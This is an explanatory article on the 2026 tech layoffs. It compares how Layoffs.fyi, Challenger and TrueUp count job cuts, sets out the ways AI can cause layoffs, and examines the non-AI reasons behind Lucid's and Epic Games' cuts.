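# Non-AI causes of the 2026 tech layoffs, from Lucid to Epic Games

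## The 2026 tech layoffs and how they are counted

The 2026 tech layoffs are the job cuts that technology companies announced during 2026, in the United States and elsewhere. The industry had already been cutting heavily for some years. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives totals of 152,922 jobs cut in 2024 and 122,549 in 2025, from Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks tech layoffs worldwide. By the start of September 2026, the site's count for the year had passed the 2025 total.

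By 2 September, Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 tech job cuts at 289 companies in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). Four very large employers made nearly half of these cuts. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, cut close to 21,000 jobs, Amazon 17,267, Dell 11,000 and Meta, the owner of Facebook, 10,400.

Much of the press and many employers blame artificial intelligence for the layoffs, but some employers gave other reasons. The electric-car maker Lucid cut about 1,500 jobs in June and cited profitability. Epic Games cut more than 1,000 in March, and its memo to staff, *Today's layoffs* (2026), attributed the cuts to people playing its video game Fortnite less. It is harder to tell how much of the whole wave AI explains, and the totals people quote to answer that question measure different things.

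### What the trackers count

All the totals start from job cut announcements, which are companies' public statements that they will eliminate some number of jobs. Companies may cut the jobs within a week, over several years, or not at all. Layoff trackers collect these announcements from news reports, company statements and official notices, and add up the numbers.

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, has run Layoffs.fyi since March 2020. Lee adds a layoff only if the press has reported it, the company has announced it, or it can be verified another way, and each entry links to its source. Lee expects the figures to be too low because many layoffs never reach the news. Lee asks readers of the site's front page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, to send in missing layoffs, so totals for past years keep changing. The 2025 total rose from 122,549 jobs at 257 companies in the NerdWallet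 article to 122,606 jobs at 278 companies by September.

The Challenger report comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month the firm counts the planned job cuts that US-based employers have announced, and sorts them by the employer's stated reason and into 30 industries, including Technology. A note in the firm's *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) explains that when a company announces a range, or a cut that will take several years, the firm records the announced figure. A similar note in its *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) adds that some of the "cuts" are workers who will take early retirement or a similar offer. Consumer-goods companies led the November count, and Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives one example from that industry, Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply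 workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges and publishes guides to economic data, gives three more reasons to treat the Challenger count with caution. The count doesn't separate layoffs from attrition (leaving a post empty when someone quits), it misses jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a long period, and it isn't seasonally adjusted, so a month is only comparable with the same month of another year. CME Group also says the count rests on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, which seems too narrow a description. In March Challenger took its largest tech entry, for Dell, from Dell's annual filing, and in July it logged 12 jobs at a Bronx hospital system that had come to notice through a union's press release.

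The trade-press figure of 196,000 comes from a third count, run by the job-search platform TrueUp. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that TrueUp had counted 196,349 people affected as of 23 October. Gonzales warns that the number includes cuts that companies have announced but not completed, and that it covers all roles at tech companies, so a recruiter or a cook counts the same as a programmer. Some tallies are looser still. The Indian business channel NDTV Profit combined announced plans, reported figures and tracker entries in its October estimate of more than 5,000 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026).

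Official records of layoffs also exist, but they have large gaps. US law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a major layoff or site closure, known as a WARN notice. Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026) describes an open dataset of 41,894 such notices, dating back to 1987 and covering 5.3 million workers. Smaller employers don't have to file, and the notices don't count workers who are pushed into resigning.

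Announcements capture only a small part of all layoffs. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) cites the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers, in which professional and business services, a sector that includes many tech roles, had 527,000 layoffs in March 2026. The Challenger count for that month was 60,620 across all US industries. The trackers record large, newsworthy cuts and miss most layoffs at small firms and most quiet dismissals.

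### Why the totals disagree

| Tracker | What it covers | 2026 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech companies worldwide, verified layoffs | 123,305 by 2 September | 122,606, full year |
| Challenger report | US-based employers in Technology, announced cuts | 178,450 through November | 153,536 through November |
| TrueUp | Tech companies, announced cuts and all kinds of job | 196,349 by 23 October | about 246,000, full year |

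Oddly, the American count is larger than the worldwide one. Its later date explains only part of the gap, since Challenger had already counted 149,023 tech cuts by the end of July, a month before Layoffs.fyi reached 123,305. The gap is surely also partly due to Challenger counting cuts as companies announce them, including multi-year plans and early-retirement offers, while Lee waits for verification. Challenger also assigns a cut to either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, so the US total may include some jobs that American companies cut abroad.

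The trackers' March 2026 totals show how much they can differ over a single company, in this case Oracle. TechRadar's *New figures show March 2026 was the worst month* (2026) put the Layoffs.fyi total at over 38,000, including 30,000 at Oracle. TrueUp counted almost 50,000, also with 30,000 at Oracle. Challenger counted 18,720 tech cuts, most of them at Dell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) noted that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had not released a total. In April, TrueUp's count fell by more than half to about 18,600, while Challenger's rose by more than three quarters to 33,361.

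The Oracle figure also changed. By September, Layoffs.fyi put it at about 21,000, a revision of roughly 9,000 jobs. That is about thirteen times the 699 jobs by which the site's 2026 total had passed its 2025 total.

### Comparing 2026 with 2025

Layoffs.fyi counted as many layoffs in the first eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so by its numbers 2026 is clearly the heavier year, though it had not yet reached the 2024 total. TrueUp, by contrast, counted about 246,000 layoffs in 2025 and had not passed that number by late October 2026. At the pace of the first ten months, its 2026 count would end at around 242,000, roughly level with 2025.

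The Challenger report allows the cleanest comparison between the two years because it covers the same months of each, but the result still depends heavily on when the comparison is made.

| Challenger tech cuts, January through | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 37,097 | 52,050 | +40% |
| June | 76,214 | 139,156 | +83% |
| July | 89,251 | 149,023 | +67% |
| November | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |

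Year-to-date tech cuts were up 83% over 2025 in early July, but only 16% in early December. Subtracting the July row from the November row gives 29,427 announced cuts from August through November, down 54% from 64,285 in the same months of 2025. The increase over 2025 comes entirely from the first half of the year, and a good deal of it from May, when tech companies announced 38,242 cuts, more than a fifth of their total through November. Any explanation of the layoffs has to fit that timing, and AI steadily taking over more work would not by itself explain the drop from August through November.

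Announced job cuts rose in tech but fell across the economy as a whole. Blumenfeld reports 692,510 cuts in all industries through November 2026, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. The main reason is that US government cuts fell 92%, to 23,794. In March 2025 alone, when the federal government was shrinking its workforce, Challenger recorded 216,915 government cuts. The drop in government cuts, about 270,000 jobs, accounts for slightly more than half of the overall decline. Retail and warehousing, each down 77%, account for most of the rest.

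Even excluding government, announced job cuts fell by more than a fifth. Tech was one of nine industries, out of 30, that announced more cuts than in 2025. A general downturn across American employers therefore can't explain the rise in tech cuts. The causes must have hit tech harder than most other industries.

### Where Lucid and Epic Games fall

Layoffs.fyi includes both Lucid and Epic, though neither is a typical tech employer. Free Press Journal found Lucid Motors on the list, and TechRadar found Epic in the March figures, with 1,000 jobs cut. Lee's description of the method has no definition of a tech company that would explain why a car maker is included.

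Challenger publishes totals by industry without a full list of companies, so how it counted Lucid has to be inferred. Lucid would naturally belong in its Automotive category. The company announced its cut on 22 June, and the figure of about 1,500 includes contractors and hourly production workers as well as full-time staff, according to HCAMag's *Lucid Motors cuts 18% of staff in second mass layoff of 2026* (2026). But Challenger's June total for the entire automotive industry was only 1,268, so it must have entered a smaller number for Lucid, entered the cut in July, or put it under another industry. The official notices give a smaller number, 841. WardsAuto found 705 workers in the notice for Lucid's Arizona plant and 136 in the one for its California headquarters. Contractors may be part of the difference, since they aren't Lucid's own employees.

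Challenger has no video-game category, and it most likely counted Epic's thousand cuts under Technology. Media had 352 cuts in March, too few to include Epic's. Entertainment/Leisure had 1,115, but that category also covers bars, restaurants, hotels and amusement venues, and including Epic would leave only about a hundred cuts for all of them nationwide. The Challenger tech total therefore probably includes Epic's cuts but not Lucid's.

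Together the two cuts come to about 2,500 jobs, or 2% of the Layoffs.fyi total, so including or excluding them barely changes that total. But the choice does affect headlines comparing 2026 with 2025, because Lucid's 1,500 jobs are more than twice the margin by which Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count exceeded its 2025 count on 2 September.

### How AI could cause a layoff

The claim that AI caused a layoff can mean at least four things, because AI can lead to layoffs even when it does none of the work of the people who lose their jobs.

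The simplest way AI can cause layoffs is by replacing workers, when software already does the work and the employer needs fewer people for the same output. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in the firm's March report that this was visible at tech companies, where AI can take over coding. Replacement can be hard to establish even in one workplace. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, cut the jobs of 12 nurses who checked whether care was necessary, which is called utilization review. The hospital had adopted new software, and the nurses' union said that AI was replacing them, but hospital leaders called that description misleading. Challenger, Gray & Christmas couldn't find out what the product was and filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

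Managers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. When the payments company Visa announced a 7% workforce reduction in July, it described an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. If managers turn out to be wrong about AI, a company may have to hire again, but their beliefs will still have caused the layoff.

Companies also lay off workers to free up money for AI. Data centres and AI chips are capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, and payroll is one of the few large costs that a tech company can cut quickly. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes Meta's decision to lay off 8,000 workers as a way to offset its AI investments, while Meta considered moving another 7,000 people into AI-related roles. Workers laid off for this reason may have done work that AI cannot do. Andy Challenger made the same point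 to the press in May, saying that the money that paid for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the jobs themselves.

Finally, AI can change the firm's market. A company that sells stock photographs or homework help may lose subscribers to chatbots and then lay off staff it can no longer afford. To the company, this looks like any other fall in sales, and its layoff announcement may not mention AI.

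These routes can overlap in one company, and they explain some statements that sound contradictory. Free Press Journal reports that Microsoft accepts that AI is reshaping how its employees work but resists describing its layoffs as AI directly replacing them. Both can be true if Microsoft cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects or to fund AI spending.

A but-for cause of a job cut is one without which the cut would not have happened or would have been smaller. Suppose a maker of payroll software loses a big customer and plans to cut 60 jobs. Before making the cuts, it buys an AI system that answers support questions. It then cuts 100 jobs instead, and its announcement credits AI. Without AI the company would have cut 60 jobs, so AI is a but-for cause of the other 40. A tracker that relies on the announcement would record all 100 as AI-attributed cuts, meaning cuts for which the employer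 named AI. If the company had credited AI purely to impress investors, critics would call it AI washing.

The same test applies to the lost customer. Without that loss, the company might still have bought the AI system but moved its support staff to other work instead of laying anyone off. In that case, the lost customer is a but-for cause of all 100 cuts, and AI is still a but-for cause of 40. The shares add up to 140% because 40 of the cuts required both causes. So evidence that weak sales or over-hiring contributed to a layoff does not by itself rule out AI, nor does evidence of AI's role by itself rule out those other causes.

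## Lucid: job cuts blamed on losses and weak demand for electric cars

Lucid builds two expensive electric cars, the Air sedan and the Gravity SUV, at a plant in Arizona. By the end of June 2026 it had accumulated losses of $17.7 billion, and it depends on money from its main shareholder, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The company cut jobs in February 2026 and again in June, and it didn't give AI as a reason either time.

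### The February and June cuts

Lucid announced the first round on 20 February and gave the details four days later in its *Form 8-K* (2026), which US-listed companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It cut about 12% of its US workforce, "excluding hourly production workers in manufacturing, logistics, and quality". Lucid expected to save about $500 million over three years and to spend $40 million to $42 million on severance and related costs. It wanted to spend less on operations while it prepared to build a cheaper midsize car, moved into robotaxis and developed driver-assistance technology. In an emailed statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Lucid Cuts Hundreds of Workers in Latest Blow to EV Industry* (2026), the company said it wanted to "operate with greater efficiency" and improve its gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of producing what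 it sells.

Silvio Napoli took over as chief executive on 1 June, and the second round of cuts followed three weeks later. HCAMag describes it as his first major strategic move. Lucid's second filing, its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 22 June, announced a reduction of about 18% across full-time employees, contractors and, unlike in the first round, hourly production workers. The company also ended the second shift at its Arizona plant. Its stated aims were profitability, positive cash flow and "aligning production plans with anticipated demand". The filing confirms press reports of a saving of about $158 million a year and lists one-off cash costs of about $32 million. Nick Twork of Lucid wrote of "difficult but necessary actions" in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *Lucid Motors Fires 18% of Workforce and Axes COO Marc Winterhoff* (2026).

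Lucid also eliminated the post of chief operating officer. Marc Winterhoff, who held it and had been interim chief executive for more than a year before Napoli arrived, left immediately. According to Parameter (2026), Lucid withdrew its 2026 production forecast.

### Which workforce the percentages refer to

Bloomberg reported the February cut as 12% of Lucid's global workforce, and Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Cutting 18% of US Staff as EV Maker Retrenches Further* (2026) repeated "global" in June. Lucid's February filing instead refers to its "U.S. workforce". The filing is more reliable because Lucid's chief financial officer signed it and the company is legally responsible for its contents. The 12% and 18% figures therefore both refer to the U.S. workforce.

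The two percentages still don't cover the same group of people. Lucid excluded hourly production workers from the February cut, but its wording doesn't make clear whether it also excluded them from the total used to calculate the 12%. The June percentage includes those workers and contractors, and applies to the smaller workforce that remained after February. Adding the two together to get a 30% cut would therefore be a mistake.

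The number of people laid off is less certain than the percentages, because neither filing gives it. Ars Technica's *Lucid lays off 1,500 workers in second big cut of the year* (2026) puts the June cut at about 1,500 people, or 18% of the workforce, which implies a workforce of about 8,300. But Bloomberg put Lucid's headcount at 6,800 at the end of 2024, apparently including staff outside the US. Lucid may have hired many people in 2025 or used many contractors, or someone may have mistakenly applied the 18% to a worldwide headcount. If the 841 workers in the official layoff notices were the whole cut, the US workforce would have been only about 4,700. If 1,500 is right, the notices did not cover about 660 people, or 44% of the total. The true number is probably between 841 and 1,500.

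Bloomberg could only infer that Lucid's February cut was in the hundreds. The expected savings from it average about $167 million a year, slightly more than those from the June round, which probably removed more people. That would make sense if the February cut mostly hit well-paid engineers and office staff. The argument that AI played no part is weaker for office work than for assembly-line work.

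### Where the money went

Lucid was using cash very quickly. The table shows its revenue and its negative free cash flow, which is the cash its operations consumed plus its capital expenditure. The first-half figures come from Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 4 August, with the first quarter worked out by subtraction. The third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) and the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *Lucid cuts its cash consumption by 30%* (2026).

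| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Cash used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $282 million | $1.44 billion |
| Second | $405 million | $1.48 billion |
| Third | $350 million | $1.04 billion |

Lucid used $2.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.6 billion in the same months of 2025. The basic problem is that its cars cost more to produce than they bring in. In the second quarter, the cost of revenue was $832 million, about twice revenue, before any spending on research or head office. Lucid also wrote down its inventory and purchase commitments by $299 million that quarter. Even if the $832 million includes the entire write-down, the remaining $533 million is well above revenue.

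The layoffs save very little compared with these sums. Lucid used about $16 million a day in the second quarter. At that rate, a year's savings from the June cuts, $158 million, would cover about ten days, and the February savings would cover about another ten.

Even so, I think the June layoffs, at least, were about money. Lucid was building cars faster than it could sell them, which was a more direct reason to cut those jobs. In the second quarter it built 4,774 cars and delivered 3,953, even after deliberately slowing production. Unsold stock and parts absorbed $576 million of cash in the first quarter and $269 million in the second, together more than a quarter of all the cash it used.

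### How weak demand was

Lucid's sales were growing, but demand was weak compared with the number of cars it had the staff and factory shifts to build. Deliveries in the second quarter were 19% higher than a year earlier, and revenue was 56% higher. At that quarter's pace, Lucid would build about 19,000 cars a year but deliver fewer than 16,000.

The US market for battery-electric cars was also shrinking by the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. In late 2025, Transport Topics' *Lucid Reports Disappointing Q3 Results* had already described slowing demand for electric cars across the industry, along with tariffs and supply problems. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers had ended on 30 September 2025.

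It is hard to tell how much the credit mattered to Lucid. CBT News' *Lucid misses Q3 output, shifts focus to Gravity SUV launch* links the end of the credit to Lucid's disappointing third quarter of 2025, but buyers could still get it until the last day of that quarter. If anything, the deadline should have hurried some of them into buying. Lucid (2025) reported revenue of $336.6 million on 4,078 deliveries that quarter, or about $82,500 a car, so the full credit was worth roughly 9% of revenue per car. A year later, without the credit, deliveries were 7% lower. Lucid probably lost some sales because the credit ended, but a drop of 272 cars in a quarter can't account for losses on this scale.

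Rivian, another American maker of electric cars, laid off some workers in the same month. De Lombaerde (2026), in *New Lucid CEO Cutting 18% of U.S. Jobs, Arizona Plant Shift*, notes that Lucid announced its cuts shortly after Rivian did. The timing fits a problem with the market they share, though Lucid's cut was deep enough to remove a whole factory shift.

Some of the trouble was Lucid's own doing. *Lucid Eyes Massive Cost Cuts, Operational Reset* (De Lombaerde, 2026) quotes an admission from August: "We have disappointed on several fronts and for far too long." *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were* (Dent, 2026) reports that Napoli gave the explanation in its title for the poor third quarter in November. Losing track of its cars would have made them harder for Lucid to sell whatever the state of the market.

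### The August reset

On 4 August Napoli announced a plan to improve cash flow by $1.4 billion in 2026. Of that, $600 million to $800 million was to come from lower inventory, about $500 million from lower capital expenditure and about $200 million from lower operating expenses. The June layoffs reduce operating expenses, but because they came halfway through the year, they could save at most about $80 million in 2026, or 6% of the plan. Most of the rest depends on building fewer cars, selling the ones in stock and spending less on plant and equipment.

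The plan has had some effect. *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Lucid built 2,954 cars in the third quarter, 38% fewer than in the second, and delivered 3,806. Its stock of unsold cars therefore shrank. Deliveries still fell short of Wall Street's estimates, according to Reuters' *Lucid’s third-quarter deliveries miss estimates as it cuts output* (2026). In its results of 9 November, Lucid (2026) reported using 30% less cash than in the previous quarter. Al-Eqtisadiah puts the savings so far at $800 million of the planned $1.4 billion.

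Lucid still depends on Saudi money. It borrowed $1.7 billion from an affiliate of the Public Investment Fund between April and August, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 28 August, and in November the fund agreed to lend up to $1.75 billion more. With that loan, Lucid has $3.75 billion available, which it expects to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the money would run out in about August 2027, so Lucid's forecast assumes further spending cuts.

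The timing is tight because Lucid's cheaper midsize car is delayed. In 2025 the company planned to start building it in late 2026, but it now aims to start in the second half of 2027. Neither the August filings nor the November coverage mentions a third round of layoffs. The 28 August filing announces three senior hires, and the reset includes more service technicians to shorten customers' waits for repairs. But another delay to the midsize car, or another bad quarter, would put the remaining jobs at risk.

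### Would these jobs have gone without AI?

The AI in Lucid's plans is meant for its cars. The February filing lists robotaxis and driver-assistance technology among the areas Lucid wanted to focus on while it cut staff. In August, Lucid made its robotaxi programme with Uber and the self-driving company Nuro one of four top priorities and placed it in a new unit, Lucid Technologies, which combines AI, driver assistance and digital work. The filings describe no AI system or new factory automation that took over the work of the people Lucid laid off.

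The production figures are good evidence that machines did not replace the factory workers. Output fell by 38% in the first full quarter after the second shift ended, as one would expect if Lucid wanted fewer cars. If machines had taken over that shift's work, the plant could have kept up its output with fewer people. Lucid would very likely have made these factory cuts without AI.

The office and engineering jobs cut in February are harder to judge, because there is no count of their output to compare. Managers may have thought AI tools would let a smaller staff cope and not mentioned it in a filing. There is no evidence that they thought this, and Lucid had little reason to hide it, since it calls itself a technology company and uses robotaxis to attract investors.

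A better argument for AI's involvement is that Lucid cut staff partly to pay for self-driving technology, much as Meta cut staff to offset its spending on AI. Lucid spent $657 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, $132 million more than a year before. That increase is close to the roughly $160 million that both rounds of layoffs would save in six months. Lucid doesn't publish how much of it went to AI, and the midsize car must account for a good part. But even with no research spending at all, Lucid would still have used more than $2.2 billion in those six months and had a stock of unsold cars. Spending on AI might have made the February cut somewhat larger, but Lucid would have needed to cut costs anyway.

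AI has also brought Lucid money and potential customers. In 2025 Uber completed a $300 million investment in Lucid, tied to the two companies' plans for self-driving cars. The investment is nearly as much as the two rounds of layoffs together should save in a year. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Lucid has also partnered with Bolt, a European ride-hailing company. The partnership aims for at least 25,000 vehicles in its first phase, more than Lucid builds in a year. Without AI, Lucid would have no robotaxi programme to attract either partner, and it might well have had to cut more jobs.

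## Epic Games: job cuts blamed on falling Fortnite engagement

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free shooting game, and Unreal Engine, a set of tools that other studios use to build games. On 24 March 2026 its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, told staff that the company was laying off more than 1,000 of them. Unlike Lucid, which is publicly traded and has to report its losses every quarter, Epic is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders have to check its explanation, falling Fortnite engagement, against what they can measure of the game.

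### What Sweeney told staff

In the memo, which Epic Games published the same day, Sweeney wrote that people had been playing Fortnite less since 2025. As a result, he said, Epic was "spending significantly more than we're making" and needed major cuts to stay funded. It had also found more than $500 million of other savings in contracting, marketing and open jobs it would no longer fill.

The layoffs probably save less than those other measures. If an employee costs Epic $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, cutting 1,000 jobs saves $200 million a year. The headline figure of 1,000 leaves out contractors who lost work and openings Epic never filled, so the total number of jobs that disappeared is higher.

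Some of the reasons Sweeney gave apply to the whole games industry. Growth had slowed, players were spending less, and costs were harder to bear. Current consoles had sold less well than the previous generation, and games were competing for people's time with other entertainment. PBS's *Epic Games lays off more than 1,000 employees as Fortnite engagement slows* (2026) gives social media as an example of such entertainment.

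Other reasons were specific to Epic. Some Fortnite seasons, as Epic calls the game's periods of new content, had disappointed players. Epic had only just begun to return to smartphones. It had also taken "a lot of bullets" as the industry's vanguard, a phrase that seems to refer to its lawsuits against Apple and Google.

In June, Sweeney put more weight on Epic's own failings in an interview for PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026). He said Fortnite's ups and downs depended more on the game's quality than on any industry trend. This admission makes his account somewhat more believable, because a chief executive would find it easier to blame the market than the product.

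Sweeney also wrote in the memo that the layoffs "aren't related to AI" and that, if AI makes developers more productive, Epic wants as many good developers as it can have.

### How much of the staff Epic cut

Epic laid off about 1,000 people, or about 20% of its staff. Variety's *Epic Games to Lay Off 1,000 Staffers* (2026) quotes a statement that just over 4,000 employees remained after the layoffs, which implies a little over 5,000 before them.

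The higher estimates of the share of staff cut are based on an old headcount. In September 2023 Epic laid off about 830 people, then 16% of its workforce, which implies about 5,200 employees before that round and 4,360 after it. If Epic still had 4,360 employees, cutting 1,000 would be a 23% reduction, the upper limit in Video Games Chronicle's *‘I’m sorry we’re here again’*. Engadget's *Epic is laying off more than 1,000 workers* rounded the old headcount down to 4,000 and put the cut at a quarter.

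After the 2023 layoffs left Epic with 4,360 employees, it must have added around 650, net of departures, before the 2026 round. By March 2026 it was nearly as large as it had been before the 2023 cuts.

### How a free game makes money

Fortnite players use real money to buy V-Bucks, an in-game currency. Sweeney told PC Gamer that most of this spending goes on cosmetic items, such as outfits and dances, that don't help anyone win. Someone who plays with friends every evening has much more reason to buy a new outfit than someone who plays once a month, so Epic depends on playing time even though it doesn't charge for it.

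Losing some players can also lead to losing more. People play Fortnite partly because their friends do, so each friend who leaves makes the game less attractive to the rest. Sweeney described "compounding losses of players" after several mediocre seasons, then compounding growth after two strong ones.

Outside creators build games within Fortnite, and Epic pays them a share of revenue. Sweeney warned in 2023 that Fortnite's growth was coming mainly from these games, on which Epic earns a lower margin, according to GamesBeat's *Epic Games lays off over 1,000 employees, citing Fortnite downturn*. Player numbers can therefore recover without Epic's profits recovering as much.

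Many of Fortnite's costs stay the same when engagement falls. A new season takes about as much design and programming whether the audience has grown or shrunk by a fifth.

### How far Fortnite fell

Independent data confirm the decline. An analyst at the market research firm Circana, which tracks console use in the United States, told GamesBeat that average hours per American Fortnite player had dipped on both PlayStation and Xbox. The analyst called this "a bit of a U.S. engagement decline". Fortnite still had more monthly users than any other game on both consoles.

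Fortnite's yearly peak of monthly users on PlayStation and Xbox also fell 28% since 2023, according to the games analyst Piers Harding-Rolls, cited in Sameteem's *Fewer People Playing Fortnite Is Just One of Epic's Many Problems*. He also compared average playtime of more than 29 hours in December 2023 with 15.4 hours a month in 2025, but this exaggerates the fall because it compares one exceptional month with a whole year.

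The month was exceptional because Epic had just brought back Fortnite's original map, and monthly users had jumped by 51%. A similar nostalgic update in late 2024 raised them by only 15%, and the late 2025 peak was 14% lower than the peak a year earlier, according to the same comments on Sameteem. If the peak fell 28% over two years and 14% in the second, it fell about 16% in the first. By this measure, the downturn began in 2024, a year earlier than Sweeney wrote, though 2023 was an unusually high starting point.

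Fortnite faced competition from Roblox, a platform for user-made games. Roblox surged from April 2025 and overtook Fortnite in average playing time and daily visits for the first time, Harding-Rolls said.

Less data is available for PC because Circana's tracker doesn't cover the Epic Games Store, where PC players get Fortnite. But Epic's review of 2025, cited by Engadget, shows that total hours on the store fell while hours in other companies' games rose by 4%. The fall must have come from Epic's own games, and Fortnite is by far the biggest of them.

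Revenue is the weakest part of the evidence. PC players spent $1.16 billion on Epic's store in 2025, including $400 million on other companies' games and $760 million on Epic's own. The $760 million excludes spending on consoles and phones, and Epic doesn't report Fortnite's share of it. Harding-Rolls said that revenues had dropped but gave no amount. Nobody outside the company can say how large the gap between income and spending was.

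### Why Epic had so little room

Epic tried to raise more money from the players it still had. On 19 March, five days before the layoffs, it began giving buyers fewer V-Bucks in each bundle. The company said that the cost of running Fortnite had "gone up a lot" and that it needed help with the bills. Carcasole notes in *Epic Games is Laying Off Over 1,000 Employees* that Epic had also raised the price of V-Bucks around the time of the 2023 layoffs.

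Epic also closed three parts of Fortnite that too few people played. Ballistic, a tactical shooter for two teams of five, and Festival Battle Stage, a competitive music game, were to end on 16 April, and Rocket Racing in October. Epic admitted that it had failed to make some modes good enough to keep a large audience. D'Anastasio (2026), in *Epic Games Pins 'Fortnite' Comeback on Disney Partnership*, reports that the Epic Games Store and Epic's mobile app store were also disappointments, and that people often blamed rushed timelines.

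Epic also lost money fighting Apple and Google over the commissions they charge and their control over which apps people can install. Sweeney has put the legal fees against Apple alone at more than $100 million, but the lost business may well have cost more. Fortnite was missing from both companies' app stores for five years (Thacker, 2026, *Epic Games lays off another 1,000 staff*).

Fortnite returned to Apple's US store in 2025 after 4.5 years of litigation, according to GamesBeat's *How a legal decision and AI tools can change the game industry*. Epic and Google announced a settlement that November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Fortune. Fortnite returned to Google Play on the day the V-Bucks change took effect, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games cuts 1,000 jobs as Fortnite slowdown forces major reset*.

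The dispute left Epic poorer, but it can't explain why the crisis came in 2026. Epic had gone without most of its mobile income for years, and that income was starting to return by March.

Sweeney's explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2023 layoffs, which he also blamed on overspending even though, by his own account, Fortnite was growing again at the time. Epic therefore spent more than it earned both when its main game was growing and when it was shrinking. Mat Piscatella of Circana told GamesBeat that the words about spending "may be doing the heavy lifting" in the 2026 memo, though he could not see Epic's costs. Michael Pachter, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought Epic had too many projects that brought in no cash, and named the store as one that had never succeeded. An Epic executive had said in February that the store was already marginally profitable.

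Falling engagement explains the timing of Epic's 2026 layoffs fairly well. Their size was probably due as much to the payroll and projects that Epic had built up again since 2023.

### Other games companies were cutting too

By the day of Epic's announcement, GamingLayoffs.com had counted more than 2,800 games-industry layoffs in 2026. A month later, Luminate's *Why Epic Games' Problems Run Deeper Than 'Fortnite'* (2026) ranked Epic's layoffs as the largest of the year so far, followed by those at the mobile-game company Playtika, Wildlight Entertainment, Meta's virtual-reality division Reality Labs, and Ubisoft.

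The games site mxdwn links recent layoffs at PlayStation, Ubisoft, EA and Riot to cost-cutting, and says that weak revenue has hit live-service games especially hard. These are games, like Fortnite, that a studio keeps updating and selling items in for years. This is a journalist's interpretation, which is weaker evidence than the companies' own filings would be. Reality Labs may be a different case, since Meta was cutting jobs elsewhere to offset its spending on AI.

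Piscatella said that the ten biggest live-service games take up just under half of the hours Americans spend playing on PlayStation and Xbox. A new game has to draw players away from one of them, and may fail after years of expensive work. Kotaku's *Tim Sweeney Pitches Epic As A Savior For An AAA Gaming Industry* (2026) reports that at Epic's developer conference in June, Sweeney described games that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and earned tens of millions. He was promoting the next version of Unreal Engine as the remedy, so he had a reason to make the problem sound severe.

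### When better tools lead to more hiring

Sweeney's argument about productivity depends on whether players will pay for the extra output. Suppose 100 developers make 100 Fortnite maps a year, and AI lets each of them make two. If players would pay twice as much for 200 maps, each developer earns the company more than before, and it should hire more. But if players only want about 100 maps, 50 developers can make them, and the company will be tempted to lay off the other 50.

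Epic's position in March looked more like the second case. It was closing modes because they hadn't found an audience, so more content was not reliably bringing in more money. In June Sweeney told PC Gamer that the games market "is not going to grow", since everybody already plays, and that developers would have to make better games for existing players. Epic could still gain from extra developers if they won players back from Roblox or other rivals. But the industry as a whole can't grow that way, because studios would mostly be taking players from each other.

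A shortage of cash can also force layoffs, because a company pays its developers every month while a new game may earn nothing for years. Suppose a developer costs $200,000 now and will bring in $300,000 two years from now. A company with plenty of cash would keep that developer, but one that is running out of money might not be able to, even if AI has made the developer more productive than ever. So Epic could want more developers in principle and still lay off a thousand people.

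The same reasoning weakens the denial, though. Once Epic had to save money, managers still had to decide how many jobs to cut. If they expected AI tools to help the remaining staff, they may have cut 1,000 jobs instead of 800. In that case, 200 of the layoffs would not have happened without AI, even though the cash shortage started the process. Piscatella was unsure how literally to take Sweeney's words on AI. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes hostility to AI among PC gamers, which gives a games company a reason to play down its use.

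The memo doesn't list the jobs that Epic cut, which would help to settle whether AI explains the layoffs. In 2023, about two thirds of the cuts were outside the development teams. Thacker sees hints of a similar approach in 2026, because the other savings include contracting and marketing. If Thacker is right, tools that write code can't account for most of the lost jobs, although AI can also do some marketing and support work.

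Epic's earlier layoffs are the best evidence for Sweeney's claim that AI didn't cause the 2026 cuts. In 2023, the company cut 16% of its staff for much the same financial reason, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and AI could do far less of a programmer's work.

### Memory chips and console prices

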